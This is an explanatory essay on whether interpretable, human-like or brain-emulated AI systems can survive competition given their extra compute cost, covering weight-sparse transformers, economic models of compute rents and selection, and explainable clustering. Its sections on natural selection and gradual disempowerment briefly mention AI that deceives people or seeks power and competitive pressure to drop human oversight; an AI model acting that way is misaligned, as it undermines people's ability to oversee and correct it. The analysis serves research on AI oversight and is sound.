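# Do interpretable, human-like and emulated AI systems cost too much to survive competition?

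## What the efficiency penalty is and how to measure it

Some developers restrict how an AI system may work so that people can understand or predict it more easily. They may require that its internal workings be readable, that it behave as a person would, or that its design copy a human brain. Such a restriction can increase the computing power the system needs, and the efficiency penalty is the size of that increase. The penalty matters because developers compete, and a rival without the restriction may get the same results with less computing power.

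Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, built small interpretable models at OpenAI by forcing most of the models' internal numbers, or weights, to zero. In one that completes Python code, an engineer can trace how the model picks the quotation mark that closes a string of text, using a mechanism with 12 parts and 9 connections. In an ordinary model that completes code about equally well, each part does a little of many jobs, so nobody can follow the working in such detail. The interpretable models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. A developer who wants an interpretable model therefore has to pay for the extra compute or accept a much weaker model.

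Compute is the amount of processing a system uses, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by weights, the numbers set during training, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all the weights in a dense model are nonzero, compared with only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

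Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and developers track its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls pretraining a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than designing software from scratch. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

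A developer pays for training compute once per model, but pays for inference compute, the processing behind each answer, every time someone uses the model. Many models write working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each extra token requires another pass through the model's layers, so a longer chain of thought raises the inference cost.

Whole brain emulation comes from a different line of research. An emulation would be a computer simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

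### Three separate constraints

A human-compatible architecture is an AI design that must meet at least one of three requirements: being interpretable, being human-like or being copied from a human brain. A system can meet any one of these without meeting the other two.

Gao and colleagues found a mechanism in one of their sparse models that is interpretable but neither human-like nor based on a brain. It determines whether the model closes one bracket or two in a Python list, which can contain further lists. One part of the mechanism switches on at every opening bracket, another averages that signal over all the text so far, and a third compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text grows, so the model should lose track of the nesting in a long list, and it did when the researchers tested this. A person may also lose count of brackets, but not because the count fades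 in proportion to the length of the text.

An ordinary dense chatbot is the opposite case. It has learned from human writing and can answer much as a person would, including the tone and typical mistakes, but its workings are obscure. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a large fraction of single weights have an explanation of their own in weight-sparse models, but not in dense ones.

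Brain-copied systems are harder to separate from human-like ones, because a successful emulation would behave like its original and so be human-like by definition. But if a team scanned a human brain and reproduced its wiring with the wrong connection strengths, the resulting system might not behave like any human. It would not be readable either, because an observer could see every number in the simulation and still not know what any of them stood for.

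An efficiency penalty measured for one constraint is therefore poor evidence about the penalty for another. The factor of 100 to 1,000 applies to one kind of readable circuit and has no bearing on how much efficiency is lost by making a chatbot's manner more human.

### Defining the penalty

The penalty k compares two systems at the same level of performance, P:

k = (compute the constrained system needs to reach P) ÷ (compute the best unconstrained system needs to reach P)

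A k of 1 means the constraint requires no extra compute. The k for training can differ widely from the k for inference. When the constraint is meant to make a system safer, k is one component of the alignment tax, which includes any extra time or compute the safe system needs and any performance it loses.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains how to calculate the "compute-equivalent gain" from an enhancement. If a smaller model with the enhancement outperforms a larger model without it, the difference in their training compute is a lower bound on the gain. To measure k, we can reverse the comparison and find the unconstrained model trained with the least compute that still matches the constrained one.

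The choices of metric and baseline in that comparison can both change the result considerably. Gao and colleagues matched their models on pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan points out, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Their factor therefore applies to raw models of Python code, and the factor for finished assistants could be higher or lower. By definition, the baseline is the best unconstrained system, but a research team usually trains its own ordinary model for comparison. If that model is worse than the best available, the measured k is too low.

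The value of k may also depend on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from a better algorithm as a function of compute, f(C): the better algorithm needs only C/f(C) of compute to match what the worse one achieves with C. If the constrained design is the worse algorithm, f(C) is k. The paper compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the Transformer's advantage in that comparison was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, so the gap grew about fourfold as compute grew thirtyfold. The penalty from a constraint might likewise be small in a small experiment and grow with compute, and nearly all experiments with constrained designs are small.

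When compute is held equal, the same penalty appears as lost performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) merged the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. On that scale, capability rises by about 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so a penalty of k at a fixed budget lowers capability by about 0.168 × ln k points. That is 0.39 points for k = 10 and 0.77 for k = 100. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56 points. A hundredfold penalty would have lowered GPT-5 to roughly the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released about a year earlier, in 2024.

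Extra compute can add little to latency, the time a user waits, if many chips work on it in parallel. A chain of thought adds to latency directly, because each token has to follow the last. Energy use depends on the hardware as well as on the number of operations. Today's AI chips work best on dense blocks of numbers and save little when zeros are scattered among them, so k can be lower when measured in useful operations than in chip-hours or electricity. Gao and colleagues see room for better software here, but doubt that networks with scattered zeros will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

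### Cost, performance and date

Which of these costs matters depends on the kind of competition. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) describes three ways a system can compete with its rivals. It is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as they do, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive to the extent that it arrives before them or not much later.

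A developer facing a penalty has some choice about where to take it. Paying k times as much keeps performance up and sacrifices cost. Holding the budget fixed sacrifices performance. Or the developer can wait until better algorithms make the constrained system affordable, and sacrifice the date. (A design can also be late for reasons that have nothing to do with compute, for instance because nobody yet knows how to build it.)

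In Kokotajlo's scenarios, the measure that matters most depends on the kind of competition. If AI progress suddenly accelerates within a single project, a system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually over decades, the arrival date hardly matters, and the designs with the best mix of cost and performance win. In a long struggle between political factions, the faction with the most capable AI advisers may win, almost regardless of their price.

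### From a penalty to a delay

How long would the wait be? Let g be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning the factor by which the training compute for a given capability falls each year. Suppose an unconstrained system needs compute F today to reach some level, so that the constrained one needs k × F. After t years of progress the constrained system needs k × F ÷ g^t. It becomes as cheap as its rival was at the start when g^t = k, which gives

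t = ln k ÷ ln g

Ho and colleagues estimate g at about 6. The table gives the delay in months at that rate and at a slower and a faster one.

| Penalty k | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| 100 | 50 | 31 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 46 | 36 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the penalty, so even large penalties mean delays of only a few years. At g = 6, the weight-sparse models would be two and a half to four years behind. But small penalties cause longer delays than one might expect. In Kokotajlo's runaway scenario, a 100-day delay is enough to lose the race, and that corresponds to a k of only about 1.6.

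The most important of the assumptions behind these figures is that the constrained design benefits from general progress, which may be false. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient, with the two gains mostly independent. Better data would probably also help a constrained model that learns from text. Better model recipes are less certain to help, since the constraint may forbid many of them. If a design had received all of the data gains and none of the recipe gains, its k would have grown 3.7-fold in six years. An emulation, whose abilities come from a brain scan, might receive neither. For a design that gains nothing from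 general progress, the formula gives no finite delay.

The value of g is also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from 1 to 50 across the three families of Llama models they used to set the slope. They also had to assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates of around three- to fourfold a year, one of them derived from falling prices. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Over that interval, a tenfold penalty equals 7 to 40 months of efficiency gains.

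Progress may also have sped up since those estimates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so this figure doesn't measure g. But if better algorithms and data caused part of the acceleration, every delay in the table is too long.

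Growing budgets also shorten the lag. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If both developers' budgets grow at that pace on top of a sixfold annual efficiency gain, a tenfold penalty means a lag of about 8 months instead of 15, and a hundredfold penalty about 17 instead of 31. The formula uses a rate for training, so it doesn't cover inference, where a model that costs ten times as much to run continues to cost ten times as much for every answer.

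### The argument from competition

The delay is a lag behind a moving target. By the time the constrained system reaches today's best level, the unconstrained rival has moved on by the same distance, and if k stays constant the gap never closes. This is why some people expect constrained designs to die out. Their argument has four premises:

1. The constraint costs compute, so k is greater than 1.
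2. The cost persists: research does not bring k down to 1, or near enough.
3. Rivals can drop the constraint.
4. Competition removes those who keep it.

If all four hold, human-compatible systems eventually disappear wherever they have to compete. Kokotajlo raises a similar worry about aligned AI in general, that at least one unaligned system will gain an advantage by taking unethical shortcuts that aligned systems won't.

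General progress alone doesn't undermine the second premise, because it leaves k unchanged. Suppose a job costs the constrained developer $100 million and the rival $1 million. A year later, at g = 6, it costs them about $17 million and $170,000, so k is still 100. Someone who only needs that one job done may soon stop caring about the difference, but someone who needs to outdo the rival is no better off.

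The third premise is about what rivals are able and allowed to do. A rule that bound all of them would make the premise false even if k were very large.

The fourth is a claim about market selection (or its military counterpart), and showing that a penalty exists is not enough to support it. Kokotajlo thinks the gains from cutting corners could plausibly be small, in which case only extremely intense competition over cost and performance would be a danger. Buyers may also pay extra for a system they can read or trust. Penalties of 1.1 and 1,000 both satisfy the first premise, but competition would have to be far more intense to eliminate the system with the smaller penalty.

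## How competition could remove less efficient systems

The idea that competition removes costly kinds of mind predates today's AI. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines that engineers learn to scan brains and run them as software, called "uploads", before anyone can write a program of human ability. Its main example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She may well agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, and a lender may fund the copy, which can repay the loan from its wages. She has reason to keep agreeing as long as lawyers' wages stay above her minimum, but each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and so lowers wages. Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, a few willing ones could fill the whole market, and wages would end up near the lowest that any one capable lawyer accepts.

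Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, the uploads that spread most will be those that earn the highest long-term return on their spending, including spending on training and leisure. Uploads that are reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a smaller share of total wealth. Those that copy themselves just because they like the company would grow numerous for a while, then lose out too. Investors would speed up the process by looking for the candidates most likely to repay a loan. Uploads would keep a standard of living high enough to stay productive, but they would give up every expense that doesn't pay for itself. The extra compute that an efficiency penalty requires is such an expense, unless someone is willing to pay for what it provides.

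Hanson's argument is mainly about uploads that want different things, while Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considered minds that differ in efficiency. In one scenario, uploads can hire separate modules for arithmetic, language or decisions, each better at its job than a whole mind would be. Uploads that keep doing everything themselves are gradually displaced by more efficient rivals. Human-type minds may be the best design only for biological neurons, which nobody can copy at will or link to other brains at high speed. Once software removes those limits, human-type minds may have no niche left. Bostrom also allows that the parts of a mind may have to fit each other so closely that human-like minds remain the most efficient. He is warning about what could happen, and he doesn't estimate how much less efficient a human-type mind would be.

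Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the argument to AI products. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which can also be met outside biology: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. For a constraint such as readability, the conditions hold if some developers keep it and others don't, if new models reuse the designs and data of old ones, and if models without the constraint spread faster. Hendrycks worries mostly about AI that deceives people or seeks power, but readability could disappear in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and describes an AI's tendency to help people develop more intelligent, less interpretable successors as a "selfish" trait.

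Hendrycks cites chess as evidence that competition has already eroded transparency. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, taught itself by playing and could also master Go, but its reasons for choosing a move were obscure. Developers moved to the opaque design because it worked better. However, the penalty in this case was extremely large, because no amount of extra compute would have enabled Deep Blue to play Go, so k has no finite value for that task. We therefore can't infer much from chess programs about whether a readable system would survive if it needed 10% more compute than its rival, or twice as much, to do the same job.

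*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes similar pressure on companies that use AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight is slower than one that lets AI systems decide, and may become uncompetitive. Investors favour firms that can expand by buying compute, because training a human expert takes years. If this is right, many firms would also lose their reason to pay for readable AI, since nobody would have time to read it. The prediction depends on AI continuing to improve, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies as common to them.

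All four arguments give reasons to expect less efficient systems to decline, but how much they decline depends on how much the efficiency penalty disadvantages them.

### The price of compute

Suppose that every AI system runs on rented chips, that any system can use any chip, and that all systems sell identical work. Let r be the rent for an hour on one chip, and let v be the value of the work that the most efficient system does in that hour. If r is lower than v, the operators of that system profit from every hour they rent, so they copy it onto more chips and bid up the rent until r equals v. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same result with a general model of an economy in which compute can do all valuable work. In that model, the price of compute settles at the amount that one more unit adds to output.

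A system with penalty k needs k units of compute to do what the best system does with one. An hour of chip time therefore brings in only v/k, which equals r/k, while its operator still pays r. The loss on each unit of compute is

r − r/k = r(1 − 1/k)

At a rent of $2 an hour, a system with a k of 1.1 loses 18 cents an hour, one with a k of 2 loses $1, and one with a k of 100 loses $1.98. No system with a k above 1 breaks even. If the best system expands so much that the price of its work falls, r falls too, and the loss stays the same fraction of the rent. Owning the chips doesn't help, because the owner gives up the $2 an hour that somebody else would pay to rent them.

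### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo showed that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse than its partner at making everything, by concentrating on what it is least bad at. People often use this principle, called comparative advantage, to argue that humans will still have paid work when machines can do every job better. That reasoning holds to some extent for people but not for a program.

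Suppose that a chip-hour rents for $2 and lets the best AI system draft two contracts or answer 20 letters. A contract is then worth $1 and a letter 10 cents. In an hour, a human lawyer can draft one contract or answer five letters. She is half as productive as the AI system at contracts and a quarter as productive at letters, so she does best to draft contracts, which earns her $1 an hour. A constrained program that produces as much per chip-hour as the lawyer does per hour would also produce at most $1 worth of work an hour, but its chip costs $2. The program isn't worth running because the best system could use the same chip to draft two contracts. The lawyer's work is still worth having because no AI system could use her brain instead.

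The lawyer's wage in this example equals the rent on the half chip-hour it would take to replace her. Restrepo derives the general rule that a person who competes with AI earns the value of the compute their work saves. Jobs that remain entirely human pay less than this, since otherwise someone would automate them. The rule also explains why comparative advantage doesn't keep any essential task exclusively human. If AI did some essential tasks and people did the rest, AI's output would grow with the number of chips while people's output stayed fixed, and the economy would run short of whatever people made. So compute moves into every essential task, and people work alongside it or do something less essential.

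A wage set in this way might be too low to live on. Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as in an economy without AI, because workers could always set up a separate zone and produce what they did before. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs scarce inputs that the AI economy also uses, although AI might also expand the supply of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, add that machines already do part of the work, so a comparison with an economy without automation can't show whether workers would gain from now on.

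The more a human body needs the same resources as a data centre, the less it protects its owner from competition with AI. Emulated people would have no such protection, because they would have to bid against other software for every hour of computing time they need.

A program could have something like a separate body if it ran on hardware that its rivals couldn't use, such as chips built only for networks with scattered zeros. Running the program on those chips would displace nothing else. But the factory that makes them could make ordinary chips instead, so the protection would last only until the existing chips wore out. The other safe position for a constrained program is a task on which its k is 1 or lower, because no rival would use the chip more efficiently.

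### When compute is a small part of the cost

So far, compute has been the only cost. Most businesses also pay for staff, buildings, data and marketing. Let s be the share of compute in the total cost of the best unconstrained product. The constraint multiplies that share by k and leaves the rest alone, so the cost of each unit rises by a factor of

(1 − s) + s × k = 1 + s(k − 1)

If a law firm spends 10% of its budget on compute and adopts a readable system that doubles its compute costs (k = 2), its total costs rise by 10% (1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1). If compute makes up 60% of an online service's costs and k is 100, its total costs rise to about 60 times what they were (1 + 0.6 × 99 = 60.4).

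| Penalty k | Loss per $1 of rented compute | Cost factor at s = 0.1 | Cost factor at s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $0.09 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 2 | $0.50 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | $0.90 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 100 | $0.99 | 10.9 | 60.4 |
| 1,000 | $0.999 | 100.9 | 600.4 |

The loss per dollar hardly changes between a k of 10 and a k of 1,000, but the system with the larger penalty must spend a hundred times as many dollars to do the same job. The cost factor takes this into account, so it is the better guide to what a customer would pay. Doubling compute can be a minor expense for a business with many other costs. The weight-sparse models, however, have penalties of 100 or more, and for a k of 100 to add only 10% to the total, compute would have to make up about 0.1% of costs.

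Even if k stays the same, s rises when a firm replaces staff with AI, because spending on compute replaces spending on wages. In Restrepo's model, compute's share of the whole economy eventually approaches 1, and the cost factor then approaches k. A system whose k stays at 2 would cost 10% more than its rival when s is 0.1, and almost twice as much when s is close to 1.

This could take a long time. Thompson and colleagues point out that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals may continue to limit growth whatever AI can do, and that automation can be technically possible but too expensive. They cite a 2024 estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already handle, human labour would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automating them halved every year. AI has improved much since that estimate, so the period may be shorter, but s still depends on prices as well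 as on what machines can do.

### Do markets remove inefficient producers?

Higher costs would eliminate an AI system only if competition drives out high-cost producers, which it often fails to do in manufacturing. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) surveys research on total factor productivity, the output a producer gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. Within a narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) gives saw-blade making as an example of such an industry. In China and India, the ratio is above 5. Most of a producer's advantage or handicap also carries over from one year to the next, since regressions of its productivity on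 its productivity a year earlier give coefficients of 0.6 to 0.8.

We can translate these gaps into efficiency penalties. If the plant at the 10th percentile needs 1.92 times the inputs for the same output, its costs are about 92% higher. An AI product's costs would rise by the same proportion with a k of about 2.5 if compute were 60% of its cost, or with a k of about 10 if compute were 10%. Many American factories have evidently stayed in business with a cost disadvantage this large.

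Syverson calls it a robust finding, in almost every country, period and industry, that more productive businesses are more likely to survive. *Firm Dynamics and Productivity* adds that they are also more likely to grow. Competition does select for efficiency, but slowly and incompletely.

How well competition removes less efficient firms depends on a country's institutions. Hsieh and Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, calculated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India if labour and capital were as well allocated between plants as in the United States. In their example, two firms are equally efficient, but one has political connections and gets cheap loans from a state bank, while the other has to borrow at high rates. The connected firm ends up with more capital than it can use well. Better allocation may have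 added 2% a year to productivity in Chinese manufacturing between 1998 and 2005, whereas allocation in India seems to have worsened between 1987 and 1994.

Some of the apparent waste may be measurement error. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021) found in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* that correcting for mismeasured inputs and outputs lowers the potential gains from reallocation by 20% in India and 60% in the United States. The American figures are therefore weaker evidence that inefficiency can persist under competition than they first appear, though a sizeable gap remains after the correction.

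Foster, Grim and colleagues mention two explanations from the literature for why the most productive firm doesn't take over its whole industry. Firms may find it slow and costly to adjust their size, and the profit from each additional sale may shrink as a firm grows, for instance because it has to cut its price to find more buyers. Hsieh and Klenow's model includes the second effect, because every plant sells a slightly different product. Without distortions, a plant's sales in this model are proportional to its efficiency raised to the power σ − 1, where σ measures how readily buyers switch between products.

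If σ = 3, for example, a firm with 10% higher costs has 83% of its rival's sales, and a firm with 60.4 times the costs has about one part in 3,600. If σ = 20, meaning that buyers see the products as nearly the same, a firm with 10% higher costs has only 16% of its rival's sales. The calculation of compute rents assumed identical work, which corresponds to an infinite σ, so it implied that a system with any cost penalty could not survive. A constrained system that offers nothing its rivals lack is close to that extreme, but one with a distinct product can survive a moderate penalty with lower sales.

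### Selection among copyable programs

Selection may work faster on AI than evidence from factories suggests. A successful manufacturer has to build plants and train workers before it can take its rivals' customers, whereas a successful program can expand as fast as its operator can rent chips. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double within days. Hendrycks imagines AIs that revise their own code so often that several generations pass in minutes. An inefficient factory may also stay open because its machines have little other use, but an operator can switch a chip from an inefficient program to a better one within an hour.

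Reinvestment widens the gap. Suppose that chips earn 50% of their purchase price in rent each year, that 20% of them wear out annually, and that owners spend all their income on more chips. An owner who runs the best system then expands their stock by 30% a year. An owner whose system has a k of 2 earns 25% and expands by 5%. If the two start with equal stocks, the second holds about 11% of the combined total after ten years. With a k above 2.5, the second owner earns too little to replace worn-out chips, and their stock shrinks every year.

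Change may also be slower. The rapid generations Hendrycks describes require programs that redesign themselves, while a new large model still needs a long training run, and customers take time to test a new system before relying on it. Hendrycks's example of evolution in software, the web browser, shows how long an inferior program can last. Internet Explorer had a reputation for being slow and insecure, but Microsoft had made it necessary for certain websites and prevented users from removing it, and retired it only in 2022. Microsoft then stayed in the market with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. An AI developer under pressure could likewise survive by copying its rivals and dropping a constraint such as interpretability. The design would disappear even though the company survived, so the survival of firms is an imperfect guide to whether their designs survive.

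### Buyers, owners and monopolists

A constrained system can also survive if buyers pay extra for the constraint. If they pay a fraction p more, the system covers its extra cost as long as s(k − 1) is at most p, so k can be as high as 1 + p/s. A 20% premium allows a k of up to 3 when compute is 10% of the cost, but only 1.33 when compute is 60%.

Some buyers want a human quality for its own sake. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for, so it is hard to see how any amount of compute could replace the athletes. Restrepo, however, treats the lack of human touch in AI care and therapy as a shortfall that more compute can make up for, and argues that few people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI with the skills of the best ones in the world. Both could be right about their own examples,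 since spectators want to watch humans compete but patients mostly want to get better.

Readability is closer to the medical case, since most customers would want it for what it lets them do, such as find errors or prove to a court how a decision was made. They might therefore stop paying the premium if a cheaper substitute served the same purpose. Bostrom, discussing how future minds might prove their qualities to each other, notes that professional auditors could verify a quality at much lower cost than an elaborate display. A buyer of AI might similarly accept an outside audit in place of a readable design. An opaque model that produces convincing explanations could also sell at the premium, since, as Hendrycks observes, a product can spread by merely appearing useful.

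Buyers also need money to pay a premium. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people now steer the economy partly by buying in line with their values, and that this influence would fade if AI took over their jobs and their incomes shrank. This would matter most for products that households buy. A hospital or bank that needed readable AI for its own protection could keep paying for it, though it would also face pressure from competitors that didn't.

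Owners can keep a constrained system running without any premium if they accept a lower return. Hanson expects people who decline to copy themselves to stay rich, because they can live on their investments, but to hold a declining share of total wealth. An owner of chips could likewise rent most of them out at full price and spend part of the income on a small constrained system. Bostrom distinguishes between being outcompeted to extinction and holding an ever smaller fraction of the world's resources. A small fraction would be enough for some purposes, such as keeping one readable system to check the work of others, but not for running most of the economy on readable systems.

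Bostrom doubts that even the small fraction would be safe. More powerful competitors might take the owners' property, openly or by getting laws changed in their favour. The owners' values might drift, or their heirs might care less. If many people would like such systems to exist, each may leave it to the others to pay. We can add that a company dependent on outside investors has less freedom to accept low returns than a foundation with its own money.

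Developers with market power can also afford constraints that make their systems less efficient. Hanson expects trained uploads to sell their labour for well above the cost of running a copy, to recover the cost of training, and suggests that families of copies might limit their own numbers to keep prices up. A developer with a similar margin could spend part of it on making its systems readable. Hendrycks tells, but rejects as highly improbable, an optimistic story in which a single well-meaning laboratory discovers human-level AI, sells it cheaply enough to discourage competitors, and so determines the character of nearly all advanced AI. He thinks it more likely that many different AIs will develop side by side.

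A dominant firm can afford to run a less efficient system, but it still has a reason to replace it, because every dollar saved on compute is additional profit. So market power protects such a system only as long as the people in charge want to keep it. Governments could change the incentive. Hanson suggests taxing copies, and Bostrom suggests taxing the more efficient kinds of mind and subsidising the human kind. But Bostrom argues that a country doing this would fall behind unless the same rules bound other countries.

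## What it costs to build a model people can read

For many prediction tasks that don't involve language, a readable model may be about as accurate as an unreadable one. Banks, courts and hospitals use models that take a few dozen facts about a person and return a score. The facts fit in a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact. A readable model for such data can be a short list of rules, while an unreadable one may average the outputs of hundreds of decision trees or pass the facts through a neural network.

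When the columns of a table are meaningful and the data is well prepared, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Many people assume this trade-off, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, included it in a chart when it announced its programme on explainable AI. The chart showed the most accurate kinds of model as the hardest to explain. Rudin objects that it was not based on data and that its axes have no units.

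Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On the same data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the results were readable, the team could find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had been generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and in the end the most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful inputs.

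In criminal justice, many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial model that estimates whether a person will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 facts about each person, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests just as accurately. (Both are right in roughly two-thirds of cases.)

Her explanation is that a table of data usually allows many almost equally accurate models, because chance limits how well anyone can predict an outcome such as an arrest or a cable failure. If that set of models is large and varied, it will often include a simple one. This isn't guaranteed, and finding the simple model can take a lot of computing. But applying three rules takes less compute than almost any alternative, so k for inference can even be below 1.

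The argument is weaker for language, because text doesn't come with its features already laid out in columns. A model that predicts the next word has to learn which features matter, and it needs an enormous number of them. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in image recognition, a similar case, although she thinks image models can be made readable in some ways without losing accuracy.

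### A price that mathematicians can prove

In clustering, where a program sorts items into groups of similar ones, we can prove how much readability worsens the result. A common method, k-means, looks for the groups that minimize the sum of the squared distances between each item and its group's average. The k in the name is the number of groups, which we write as m here to distinguish it from the efficiency penalty. The best grouping may depend in a complicated way on all the facts about each item.

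Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, required a small decision tree to define the groups. Each question in the tree compares one fact with a threshold, and each final branch is one group, so a tree for m groups has m − 1 questions. The price of explainability is a ratio of costs:

price = (cost of the best clustering by such a tree) ÷ (cost of the best clustering of any kind)

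One of their data sets makes a small example. Suppose that six shoppers rate three products, with 1 for like, 0 for neutral and −1 for dislike:

- Three fans: (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)
- Three critics: (0, −1, −1), (−1, 0, −1) and (−1, −1, 0)

The best two groups are the fans and the critics. The fans' average is ⅔ for every product, and each of the three fans is a squared distance of ⅔ from it, which adds up to 2. The critics' squared distances also add up to 2, for a total of 4. A tree for two groups can use only one question, such as "Does this shopper like the first product?" That puts two fans in one group and leaves the third fan, who is neutral about the first product, with the critics. The squared distances add up to 1 for the pair and 6.5 for the mixed group, for a total of 7.5. Every other useful question gives the same result, so the tree's total is 7.5 ÷ 4 = 1.875 times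 that of the best two groups.

Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the price of explainability for two groups is at most 4. For m groups, they showed that the worst case grows at least as fast as log m and at most as fast as m². *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) lowered the upper limit to the order of m × ln ln m, only slightly above known cases in which the price grows in proportion to m. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) still lists that limit. For k-medians, a related method that adds up plain distances instead of squared ones, the 2023 paper found that the worst case is exactly 1 + (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(m − 1)), or about 3.8 for ten groups.

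The price of explainability is usually much lower on real data than in these worst cases. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) cites experiments in which it was close to 1 on several real data sets, and derives bounds that depend on the data to explain why.

Extra compute can't remove this loss, because no single question separates the fans from the critics. Allowing more complicated trees can remove it. *SpEx* (2025) describes earlier work with an extended kind of tree that can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though it arguably explains less. Language models have a similar trade-off between readability and performance, but extra compute can recover some of the lost performance.

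### How weight-sparse models become readable

The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, with their penalty of 100 to 1,000, leave each neuron only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary model. Training produces this in several steps:

1. The model starts with all its connections. After every update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero.
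2. The number of weights it may keep falls steadily over the first half of training. Models that lose their connections gradually end up better than models that start without them.
3. The program also limits how many neurons can be active at once, to about one in four.
4. Each neuron keeps at least four connections, because neurons that lose all their connections stop contributing.

With so few connections, the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, so individual neurons more often stand for something a person can name.

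To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in Python, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program froze as many parts of the model at their average values as it could while the model still gave the right answers. The remaining parts form a circuit. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. Deleting only the circuit ruined the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

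One circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. When the program creates the variable, the model copies the variable's name to the place where its type appears. When the name comes up again, the model uses it to find that place and read the type. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The parts that match quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them, so someone might find that circuit without knowing what to look for. The parts that count brackets have 283 connections, so that circuit would be much harder to find this way.

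*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* applied a stricter test to single weights. A language model wrote a rule for when each weight matters, and the researchers checked the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% passed in a hybrid with a sparse core and a dense output layer. In two dense models, 1.5% and 0.4% passed. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no short explanation that passed the test.

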